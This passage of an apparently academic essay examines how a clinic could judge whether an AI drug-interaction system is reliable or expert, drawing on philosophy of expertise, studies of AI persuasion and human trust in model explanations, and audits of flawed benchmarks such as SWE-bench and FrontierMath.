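Humphreys raises another difficulty, that counting errors ignores how bad they are. Suppose the system has answered 9,990 of 10,000 questions correctly, or 99.9%. It then tells a doctor that methotrexate and trimethoprim are safe together, although the combination can fatally damage the bone marrow. Its share of correct answers barely changes, but the clinic might reasonably stop using it. Humphreys calls such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors, and he thinks one of them can be enough to withdraw the judgment that an algorithm is reliable.

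Durán replies that these errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. The Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after about 37 seconds of flight, is a good example. Its software put a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it for the new rocket's flight path. Formal verification, a mathematical check of what a program does, would have caught the fault. The investigators could name the missing check because they could find the faulty line of code. People can rarely trace a language model's isolated wrong answer about methotrexate to such a precise cause. Someone who accepts Durán's reply therefore risks blaming every serious error on a missing indicator afterwards, without being able to say beforehand which indicator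 was missing.

### Amendments from 2026

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic theory but propose three changes. They point out that the process that leads to a belief includes a person's interpretation of the output as well as the algorithm. Their example is a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. At the clinic, a pharmacist would know that "no interaction found" may mean only that nobody has studied the pair, but a new doctor might read it as a guarantee of safety.

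Schmidt and Blatt next amend the words "most of the time", which would literally allow a system that is right in 51% of cases. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, drawing on a debate in epistemology about whether knowledge depends on what is at stake. Someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays may know it well enough if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but perhaps not if it would ruin her. They also want separate limits for different kinds of error. This suits the clinic, where a missed interaction can kill a patient and a false alarm usually wastes a doctor's time. They don't give figures for these limits.

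The last change is the most useful to people without expertise. Process reliabilism by itself requires only that the process is reliable, whether or not anyone has evidence of this. But the clinic has to give reasons for its choice, and it can hardly assess the developer's tests itself. Schmidt and Blatt therefore call for certifiers, independent institutions that apply recognised standards and stay under the scrutiny of other experts. Certifiers might run something like clinical trials, and they would have to examine both the system alone and how users interact with it. They would also need a record of the main components, the design choices and the problems that the developers foresaw, which Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model. This requires some of the transparency that Durán hoped to do without.

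Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, go further and assess the human and the AI system as a team. They add an indicator called complementarity, which is present when the team makes fewer or less costly errors than either member would alone. If L stands for the average cost of the errors on a set of cases, the condition is:

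L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Suppose the clinic's doctors alone misjudge 20% of drug pairs and the system alone misjudges 10%. If the doctors misjudge only 7% when they use the system, the team achieves complementarity, because it does better than either would alone. If they misjudge 12%, they have improved but still do worse than the system alone, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

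The second outcome may be more common. Ferrario and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that teams of a human and an AI often outperform the human alone but on average do not beat the better of the two members. On prediction tasks, the teams did worse on average than the better member. A doctor's review of each warning is therefore not automatically a safeguard.

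Complementarity is also a relative measure. If the doctors misjudged 50% of pairs, the system 45% and the team 40%, the team would achieve complementarity but still be too inaccurate to be useful. If the system never made a mistake, no team could do better, so complementarity cannot be necessary for reliability. The three philosophers therefore treat it as one indicator among others, including staff training, monitoring after the system enters use, clear accountability and a procedure for updates. Their account of reliability ends with a checklist of what to report, but like Durán's earlier work, it gives no formula for combining the items.

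### The argument that a machine cannot be an expert

A critic could grant that the clinic's system passes every one of these tests and still deny that it is an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, take this position. (Two of them are also among the defenders of human-AI teams.) They oppose scholars who infer from a system's high accuracy that people should treat it as an expert and may even be obliged to rely on its predictions. Their argument comes from virtue epistemology, which judges beliefs by the intellectual abilities and character of whoever holds them. It has roughly this form:

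1. An expert in a field must have a suitable relation to understanding that field and must display intellectual abilities in forming judgments about it.
2. AI systems do not have this relation to understanding.
3. AI systems do not display these intellectual abilities.
4. Therefore AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions are.

The argument is valid, and the first premise needs only one of the other two to support the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first premise or both of the others. The conclusion means that we can't infer that the system is an expert from the fact that it is nearly always right. It doesn't count against the system's accuracy, so the clinic could accept it and still use the system every day.

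They propose that if a human successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid that can be an expert. A hospital pharmacist who knows when to doubt the system could become part of such a hybrid. It is less clear that the clinic's doctors could, since they want the system because they lack a pharmacist's knowledge.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) offer support for the second premise for language models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one. They describe this process as a random walk through a graph of tokens. They argue that nothing in the walk distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, so the model does not form beliefs about the world, and a larger model only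 estimates the probabilities better. In their view, connecting the model to documents and other tools makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing."

Their description of how the text is produced is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A large network computes the probabilities from all the preceding text, and the graph does not show what that computation involves. One could also describe a pharmacist's dictated answers as a sequence of words with certain probabilities, and this would not show whether she understands pharmacology. Tests of whether models apply concepts consistently are better evidence about their understanding than the fact that they generate one token at a time.

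### The free rider and Ramanujan

Grundmann uses the case of Max, the free rider who relays his friend Andrew's answers, to argue that reliability and power are not sufficient for expertise. He uses Ramanujan to argue that understanding is not necessary. He concludes that experts have more evidence about their field than most people do, reason better from it, and are competent enough as a result. By this definition, Ramanujan is an expert, but Max is not, because he cannot reason from mathematical evidence.

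A language model resembles Max in that most of what it can tell the clinic about medicines comes from text that pharmacologists wrote. The resemblance is closest when it copies an answer from an interaction database. But Max can ask Andrew to work out the answer to a question that no pharmacologist has answered in print, whereas a language model without access to an expert has to answer it alone. If its answers to such questions are usually right, it is doing something that Max cannot do, and the comparison with Ramanujan becomes more natural.

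The comparison with Ramanujan is also limited, because he often could not supply a proof, while a language model supplies an explanation whenever someone asks for one. That explanation may sound right even if it played no part in producing the answer.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine would group the model with Max, since on their premises it lacks both understanding and intellectual abilities of its own. Ramanujan is a harder case for them, but they could count him as an expert and still exclude the model. They could say that he displayed extraordinary intellectual ability, or agree with Eder and Brössel that his insights were a kind of understanding. The model is more likely to qualify as an expert under Grundmann's definition, which doesn't require understanding. The dispute would then be about whether a model possesses evidence and reasons from it, or merely reproduces the conclusions of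 people who did.

Computational reliabilism does not require the clinic to decide. If Max's answers are dependable, someone who asks him is justified in believing them, and Andrew is part of the process that makes them dependable. Ramanujan's solutions could have justified belief in the same way, but the evidence to look for is different. For Max, one would check that Andrew is competent and that Max repeats him accurately, whereas Ramanujan was not repeating anyone, so one would have to examine his results. A clinic whose system quotes a database can ask about the database, but it needs evidence about the system's own performance for answers that the system works out itself.

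### Expert, authority or instrument

Some philosophers ask whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority, rather than whether it can be an expert. In Grundmann's sense, a layperson treats someone as an authority if she accepts that person's judgments in the field regardless of her own reasons. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* cites Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, who are less strict about authority than about expertise. A working-paper version of their article, *Experts or Authorities?* (2023), suggested that language models might make some form of epistemic authority possible for future systems. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, a notice about the finished article, attributes to them the view that AI can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts".

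Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is more willing to treat AI systems as authorities. He argues that some qualify because of their demonstrated reliability and superiority to the user. But he rejects what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. A clinical example shows why one might reject it. Suppose the system warns against a pair of drugs, but the doctor knows that the patient stopped taking one of them last month. Her reason concerns this patient, not pharmacology, and the system never received it. Under a strict rule of replacement, she would have to ignore it or argue that it falls outside the system's field.

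Calling the system an authority therefore settles less than it seems to, because the clinic still has to say which of the doctor's reasons the system's output should override. A reliable system can also be wrong about a patient because of something missing from the list.

Another dispute is whether an AI system is more like a human expert or a scientific instrument. The comparison affects what evidence people look for. They test a thermometer against known temperatures and ignore its reputation, but they ask an expert about her training and reasons. In 2026 the philosopher Boisseau criticised the popular analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI, like an expert, could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They reject Boisseau's objections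 and suggest that something can belong to both categories.

If the analogy means that, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine's argument doesn't refute it, since a thing can resemble an expert in one respect without being one. But anyone who uses the analogy then has to defend the particular resemblance they rely on. The fact that a doctor may defer to a pharmacist's answer doesn't show that she may judge a language model by the same signs, such as a good examination result or a confident manner.

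Eamon Duede had already argued in 2022 that trust in instruments and trust in experts rest on different grounds, and that trust in deep learning reduces to neither. His view fits the clinic's system better than calling it an instrument or an expert would. Unlike a thermometer, the system answers questions that its makers did not foresee, and nobody has a theory that predicts its errors as physics predicts a thermometer's. Unlike a pharmacist, it has no professional training that would let the clinic infer one skill from another. Majszak and Sartori could accept both observations. They differ from Duede mainly over whether to call such a system both an instrument and an expert or neither, and the clinic would have to collect much the same evidence either way.

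### Reliable answers and what the title of expert adds

The clinic needs answers about drug interactions to be right often enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A human expert usually offers more than reliable answers, and people can easily assume that a reliable system will too.

A doctor may need an explanation as well as a reliable answer. Some antacids stop the gut from absorbing certain antibiotics, so the patient can take the two medicines a few hours apart. If one drug slows the liver's breakdown of another, a gap of a few hours may make little difference. A doctor who knows the mechanism can choose what to do. A system could meet part of this need by also giving reliable advice on whether to separate the doses, lower one of them or change the drug. But the doctor might still not understand the reason for the advice, and she would need to understand it to notice when the advice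 does not suit her patient.

Accuracy does not make a system responsible for its advice. A pharmacist who gives careless advice can lose her licence. On Quast's definition, a system that cannot bear responsibility is not an expert, even if it never errs. To address this, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán include accountability among the indicators for the whole team. The clinic can do the same by deciding who answers for a prescription before anyone relies on the system.

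How a system handles new cases matters most for its reliability. An AI system that lacks the understanding Scholz counts among the symptoms of expertise would probably do worse on unfamiliar combinations of medicines than its results on familiar ones suggest. The clinic will meet unfamiliar combinations because manufacturers keep introducing new medicines.

The clinic could test whether the system only repeats published drug interactions, and it wouldn't have to settle what understanding is to do so. It would choose medicines approved after the developer collected the system's training data, give the system the official information about how the body breaks each one down, and ask which older drugs are likely to interact with it. A hospital pharmacist would have to mark the answers. A system that only repeats published pairs would do badly, and one that did well would be more useful to the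 clinic, even if philosophers did not consider it an expert.

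## The view that outsiders cannot use the indicators

The test with new medicines needs a pharmacist to mark it, so the clinic would have to decide which pharmacist to believe. If two pharmacists marked the same answers differently, the doctors would face the problem they had hoped the test would solve. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy thinks outsiders are in this position whenever experts seriously disagree. He accepts that criteria such as Goldman's five sources of evidence separate reliable experts from unreliable ones, but denies that people without expertise can apply them when they most need help.

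### Extending trust and grounding it

Levy argues against an ambition he finds in Goldman, which is to show that laypeople can have good reasons for trusting particular experts. The philosopher John Hardwig had held that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts but cannot have such reasons, so those who trust the right expert are lucky. If Goldman succeeded, we could use his criteria to judge whether a novice trusts well or badly.

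Levy replies that both novices usually apply the same criteria. People who accept mainstream climate science and people who reject it both pay attention to credentials, but they reach opposite conclusions because they began by trusting different institutions and people. In his view, the criteria let us extend the trust we already have to a new person or claim, but they cannot be the basis for that trust. For example, a doctor who trusts a university will trust a pharmacist with a degree from it, but the degree would not remove any doubts she had about the university.

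Levy supports this by comparing laypeople who pick a side in an expert dispute to experts who engage in what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. An expert trespasses when she settles a question in another field by her own assessment of the evidence, as a virologist might if she ruled on whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Trespassers are usually less reliable than the field's own experts, so learning that a judgment came from one is a reason to distrust it. He argues that the laypeople are at least as unreliable as trespassers. The clinic's doctors would be trespassers in the original sense, because they would be medical experts ruling on pharmacology.

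The comparison is weaker if choosing a source takes less knowledge than answering the question. I can find out which of two forecasters is more often right about rain without learning any meteorology. Levy answers that easy cases like this do not turn into lasting disputes: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now." This reply protects his argument by limiting it to disputes that remain after people have applied the easy criteria. A clinic considering a new AI system may not be in such a dispute, since perhaps nobody has made the easy checks yet.

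### Argumentative skill

Levy thinks watching two experts argue exposes only people who don't know the subject or argue badly. A company with a product to defend can hire someone who knows the subject and argues well. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

Grundmann also gives argumentative skill no substantial weight. He cites a German television debate from January 2019 about whether nitrogen oxides from traffic harm people at concentrations around the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, argued that if such concentrations were harmful, smokers would die within months, because they inhale concentrations a million times higher. Heinz-Erich Wiechmann, an epidemiologist, spoke awkwardly and cited numbers from countless studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, but he had never done research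 on nitrogen oxides. Wiechmann had, and the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared his view.

### How people judge an AI system's answers

Language models weaken this indicator further, because they now argue better than professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

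Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims. Across the 13 groups of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was associated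 as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These AI systems were told to persuade, and the topics were policies on which informed people disagree, so the results do not carry over directly to a doctor asking about two drugs. The AI systems' effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. That fading would help little in the clinic, where a doctor acts on an answer within minutes.

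In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues gave 301 people 40 factual questions each, with a model's answer to every question, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first part of the study, participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, these participants rated the right one higher about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers were higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of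 it to readers.

In the second part, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Long ones raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, long explanations were typically 115 words and short ones 34. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they kept the model's. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases.

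These models are old, and they got only about half to two thirds of the questions right because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't help readers recognise the ones that remain. A doctor reading about medicines knows more than most of these participants knew about their questions, and she would probably catch errors about common drugs. For rare drug combinations, she is much closer to the participants' position.

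Levy uses ChatGPT to illustrate a failure that anyone can observe, since a model that breaks down produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. The clinic should worry instead about a clear, detailed but wrong answer about two drugs. The experiments suggest that readers without the relevant knowledge rarely notice such errors.

### Agreement among experts

Levy rates agreement among experts more highly. If most of an expert's peers share her view, an outsider should become more confident in it, and a consensus is usually easy to find because newspapers report it. Agreement is harder to use as an indicator when someone disputes how the consensus arose. Climate contrarians, for example, rarely deny that most climate scientists disagree with them, but they say that the scientists follow one another or give in to political pressure.

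To answer that charge, an outsider has to judge whether the experts formed their opinions independently enough. They need not be completely independent, because science depends on trust between scientists. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's part of the work, and a biologist relies on evolutionary theory without being an expert on it. Some deference is healthy, but the right amount differs between fields and even within one field. Levy concludes that only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell sensible reliance from herding. Citation counts do not help, since dissenters will say the mainstream ignores their work, and the mainstream will say the work isn't good enough to cite.

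Suppose that 20 hospital pharmacists recommend the clinic's AI system. Their recommendations add little to the developer's own evaluation if all 20 have read only that. They add a great deal if each pharmacist has tried the system on her own patients' lists, even though all 20 rely on the same laboratory studies of liver enzymes. Levy seems too pessimistic here, because the doctors can ask the pharmacists whether they tested the system themselves, and can understand the reply without knowing any pharmacology. The doctors still could not say exactly how much the 20 opinions are worth, but they could tell these two situations apart, provided that the pharmacists answer honestly.

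### Starting from the scientific community

Grundmann also thinks most indicators are of little use to laypeople. Success in teaching is a poor sign, because people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. Degrees and prizes reflect past competence, which can disappear. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he began to deny that HIV causes AIDS. Acceptance by a journal shows only that a paper seemed important and well argued to the reviewers, who may still think it is wrong. That leaves agreement, which a layperson can use only if she already knows who the experts are.

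Grundmann's way out of this circle is to start from science as an institution. When science works properly, it admits only trained or talented people and excludes no position, identity or method. Its members compete openly, and it rewards critical thinking and rigour. Research aims at truth, free from outside pressure, and the main standard is agreement among independent judges. Grundmann thinks laypeople can know that science works roughly like this without knowing any particular field. They can therefore treat members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense and follow the majority view among them. They should stop deferring to it if they learn that science has broken its own standards, as Soviet biology did when the state imposed Trofim Lysenko's theories on it.

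Grundmann says that viewers of the television debate could have settled the matter by quickly checking Wikipedia, where they would have learned that Köhler directed a hospital and did not belong to the relevant research community. But 113 people, most of them medical doctors, had signed Köhler's statement. A viewer had to know that lung doctors are not necessarily the right people to ask about the effects of air pollution on a population, and Levy says outsiders lack this kind of knowledge. She also had to trust Wikipedia and the scientific community, so Grundmann's method works mainly for people who already trust science. The clinic's doctors do, so the more pressing difficulty for them is that his method selects people, and they want to assess a machine.

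### What could play this part for AI systems

A general-purpose AI system does not go through anything like a doctorate and years of criticism by competitors before doctors can ask it questions, so some other institution would have to do the selecting. Schmidt and Blatt's certifiers are one proposal. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) make another in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, written on behalf of Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations. They argue that developers cannot credibly grade their own products, and that regulators can demand tests but rarely know a field well enough to design them. In their scheme, senior experts explain how they judge an AI system's answers, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. A second group of experts applies the standards to sample answers, and an automated judge learns to reproduce their verdicts.

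Parts of this resemble Grundmann's standards for science. Goldfarb and colleagues look for experts whose work exposes them to challenge, and they put people with different viewpoints on each panel. The judge agreed well with the experts' consensus on the neutrality of AI answers about the news, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet published such a result for medicine. They also keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them. This is sensible, but the clinic could not inspect the questions and would have to trust a company with a commercial interest in selling evaluations.

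A regulator can compel a developer to hand over evidence, and a professional society of pharmacists has the knowledge to interpret it. Together they would come closer to what Grundmann describes than either would alone, especially if rival testers could publish criticism of their verdicts.

The clinic may also be able to rely on personal contacts. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, agrees that credentials, track records and similar signs are not enough for laypeople to tell experts from charlatans, and thinks they become less reliable as the stakes rise. He recommends forming trusting relationships with experts in neighbouring fields. Members of a hospital team do not check one another's qualifications before a meeting, because the hospital has already checked them and has ways of catching mistakes. One of the clinic's doctors might know a kidney specialist who works with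 hospital pharmacists every day, and the specialist could say which of them to ask about the AI system. Watson thinks a non-expert without such a contact may have to suspend judgment.

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that even with excellent testing, there would be no person who can answer for the system. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance on the grounds that a person can betray our trust, whereas a thing we rely on can only disappoint us. Scientists often cannot check their colleagues' work, so they have to trust them in this stronger sense. Instruments used to fit into the same arrangement, because a scientist who doesn't understand a microscope can trust the people who built it, who do understand it and can take responsibility for it.

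With many AI systems the chain of trust breaks here, because even the developers cannot fully follow how the system reaches its results. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for such a system, including for value judgments such as how many false alarms about drug interactions are acceptable to avoid missing a fatal interaction. She grants that the reliability tests described by Durán and Formanek match what scientists actually do, but she denies that tests repair the chain, because users still depend on a process that no accountable person understands. Her example is a small printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious mistake that looked plausible.

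Her standard may be stricter than the clinic needs. Doctors prescribe lithium although nobody fully understands how it works, and they trust the people who ran the trials and approved the drug. Someone could similarly take responsibility for a test of an AI system, including choosing fair questions, reporting bad results along with good ones, and warning users when new errors came to light. If that person hid a failure, they would have betrayed the clinic's trust, so at least part of the chain would be back in place. But nobody could yet explain why the system got a particular pair of drugs wrong, or say with confidence which other pairs the same fault affects.

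### Testing the system instead of choosing whom to believe

The best reply to Levy is that his argument concerns human experts, whom outsiders can hardly test. A pharmacist won't take a 500-question test for every clinic that asks her for advice, but an AI system can answer that many questions in an evening, at little cost, and again after every update. Anyone can mark the test if the answers are already known.

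The clinic could test the AI system on 250 pairs of drugs that its interaction checker grades as dangerous and 250 for which the checker lists no interaction. Suppose the system misses 5 of the dangerous pairs (2%) and raises false alarms about 40 of the others (16%). The doctors have then measured its error rates without judging an argument or a reputation. None of Goldman's five sources gives an outsider evidence this direct about a human expert.

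But somebody has to vouch for the answers. In this test the editors of the interaction checker do, so Levy could say that the clinic has merely extended its trust from them to the machine. That is true, but it concedes less than it seems to, because the doctors already rely on the checker when they prescribe and have stated exactly what they are taking from it.

Choosing the questions is harder. The clinic wants the AI system partly for drug combinations that the checker's editors have not assessed, and a test made entirely of assessed pairs would leave those out. Choosing questions that represent rare combinations requires knowing what makes a combination difficult, for instance that three drugs compete for the same liver enzyme. The test therefore still requires the knowledge of pharmacology that the doctors lack, but at an earlier stage.

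A clinic's staff know the common drug interactions, and if a system misses several of those, they can reject it without asking anyone. A system that passes may still fail on rare combinations. To test for those, the clinic needs a pharmacist to write harder questions and check the answers. She has to do this only once for each version of the test, so 50 clinics could share the cost and pay a second pharmacist to look for faults in her work.

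## What a benchmark score shows

The clinic could pay a pharmacist to write a test, but it would probably start with published scores. Suppose again that its AI system got 95% on a published test of drug interactions. By itself, this means only that the system's answers matched the answer key on 95% of the questions. To infer that the system is competent, the clinic must also assume that the key is right, that the questions represent the field, that answering them takes the same ability in a machine as in a person, and that the test resembles the clinic's work.

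### Constructs and construct validity

Knowledge of medicines is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly the way a nurse can measure a patient's height. They judge a test by its construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. A model can lose marks even when its reasoning is correct, for example by writing "twelve" where the key has "12".

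*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different abilities. For example, two tests of drug interactions should rank AI systems similarly, and their rankings should not just match those from a grammar test. Predictive validity matters more for the clinic. A test has it if its scores predict how well systems later do on work outside the test.

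### Errors in the answer key

Programming benchmarks seem to avoid disputes about right answers, because a computer can run the code to check whether it works. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a real fault in open-source software and has to change the code to fix it. The model passes if the changed code passes tests that the model was not shown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company made this version of the benchmark in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500.

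OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems that had passed the review and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one test accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

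The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed problems among the 138 that were audited. The auditors chose those problems because o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and problems with unfair tests are likely to be more common in such a group. The 82 flawed problems they found make up 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. There may be more among the problems that nobody audited. An audit of failures is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because models pass those tests.

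If no legitimate solution could pass the 82 flawed problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so their remaining failures were weak evidence of any limit on their ability. Their successes had also become doubtful evidence of ability, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one case it used knowledge of the software's later release notes, a sign of contamination.

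OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this second review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

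*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it covers fewer kinds of flaw. OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if their tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

Those lax tests help explain how models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would get only 70 points from them, so at least ten points of the best score must have come from broken tasks. The model may have passed lax tests, guessed what the hidden tests required, or memorized the original code.

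FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and a human review followed. As of June 2026, Epoch had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same.

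A stable ranking is reassuring to someone who only wants the best model. The clinic also needs to know how often the system is wrong, and a faulty answer key distorts that much more than it distorts the ranking. Suppose two systems take a test of 1,000 drug questions whose key is wrong on 50, and one system is right on 990 questions and the other on 960. If neither repeats the key's mistakes, they will score about 94% and 91%. The test ranks the better system first but makes it look six times as error-prone as it is. It also obscures that the weaker system makes four times as many mistakes as the better one.

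The clinic should therefore ask the test's publisher whether pharmacists have reviewed the questions that the best systems "failed" and a random sample of the questions those systems passed.

### Whether the questions represent the field

A benchmark with an accurate answer key can still test the wrong things. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models published at leading conferences by the end of 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of possible questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain.

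Borrowing exam questions for a benchmark can cause problems, as Bean and colleagues illustrate with the American mathematics competition AIME. Students take AIME without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME results therefore do not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

An exam for pharmacists could mislead the clinic in a similar way, by concentrating on the famous dangerous pairs that every pharmacist must know. Suppose that 80% of the questions on the published test concern common pairs and 20% concern rare ones, and that the system gets 99% of the common pairs right but only 79% of the rare ones. If wₖ is the share of questions of kind k and aₖ is the system's accuracy on them, its score is:

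Σ wₖaₖ = (0.8 × 99%) + (0.2 × 79%) = 95%

But the clinic's doctors know the common pairs and mostly ask about the others. If 80% of their questions concern rare pairs, the same system will be right only 83% of the time:

(0.2 × 99%) + (0.8 × 79%) = 83%

Nothing is wrong with the test or the system in this example. If the publisher reported accuracy separately for common and rare pairs, the clinic could work out the second figure itself. That breakdown would be more useful to the clinic than a more precise total.

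A score is also less precise when it is based on fewer questions. If the system got 95 out of 100 randomly chosen questions right, its true accuracy on questions of that kind could easily be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

The review also found better practice. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, although almost half of those definitions were contested, and 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. All these percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment, and two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The finding that real-world tasks are rare probably does not depend on such fine judgments, because their share is so small.

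### Exams designed around human mistakes

People accept short exams as evidence of broad knowledge because human misunderstandings follow patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such exams may miss a machine's misunderstandings if they follow different patterns from ours.

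They make the argument precise as follows. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that gives 1 to the texts it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ the set that language models can have. A keystone S is a smallest possible set of questions for which the following holds:

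if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets every keystone question right must have understood the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations in Fₕ, so a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still have an interpretation other than f\*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

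They conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if Fₗ = Fₕ. That condition is stricter than necessary. A keystone would still work if a model made mistakes that no human makes, provided those mistakes showed up on the keystone's questions. Its validity depends on how often models pass it and then fail elsewhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to recognise examples, produce examples, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

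The models failed on 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. On the recognition tasks, they gave the wrong answer about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published failure rate for recognition is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

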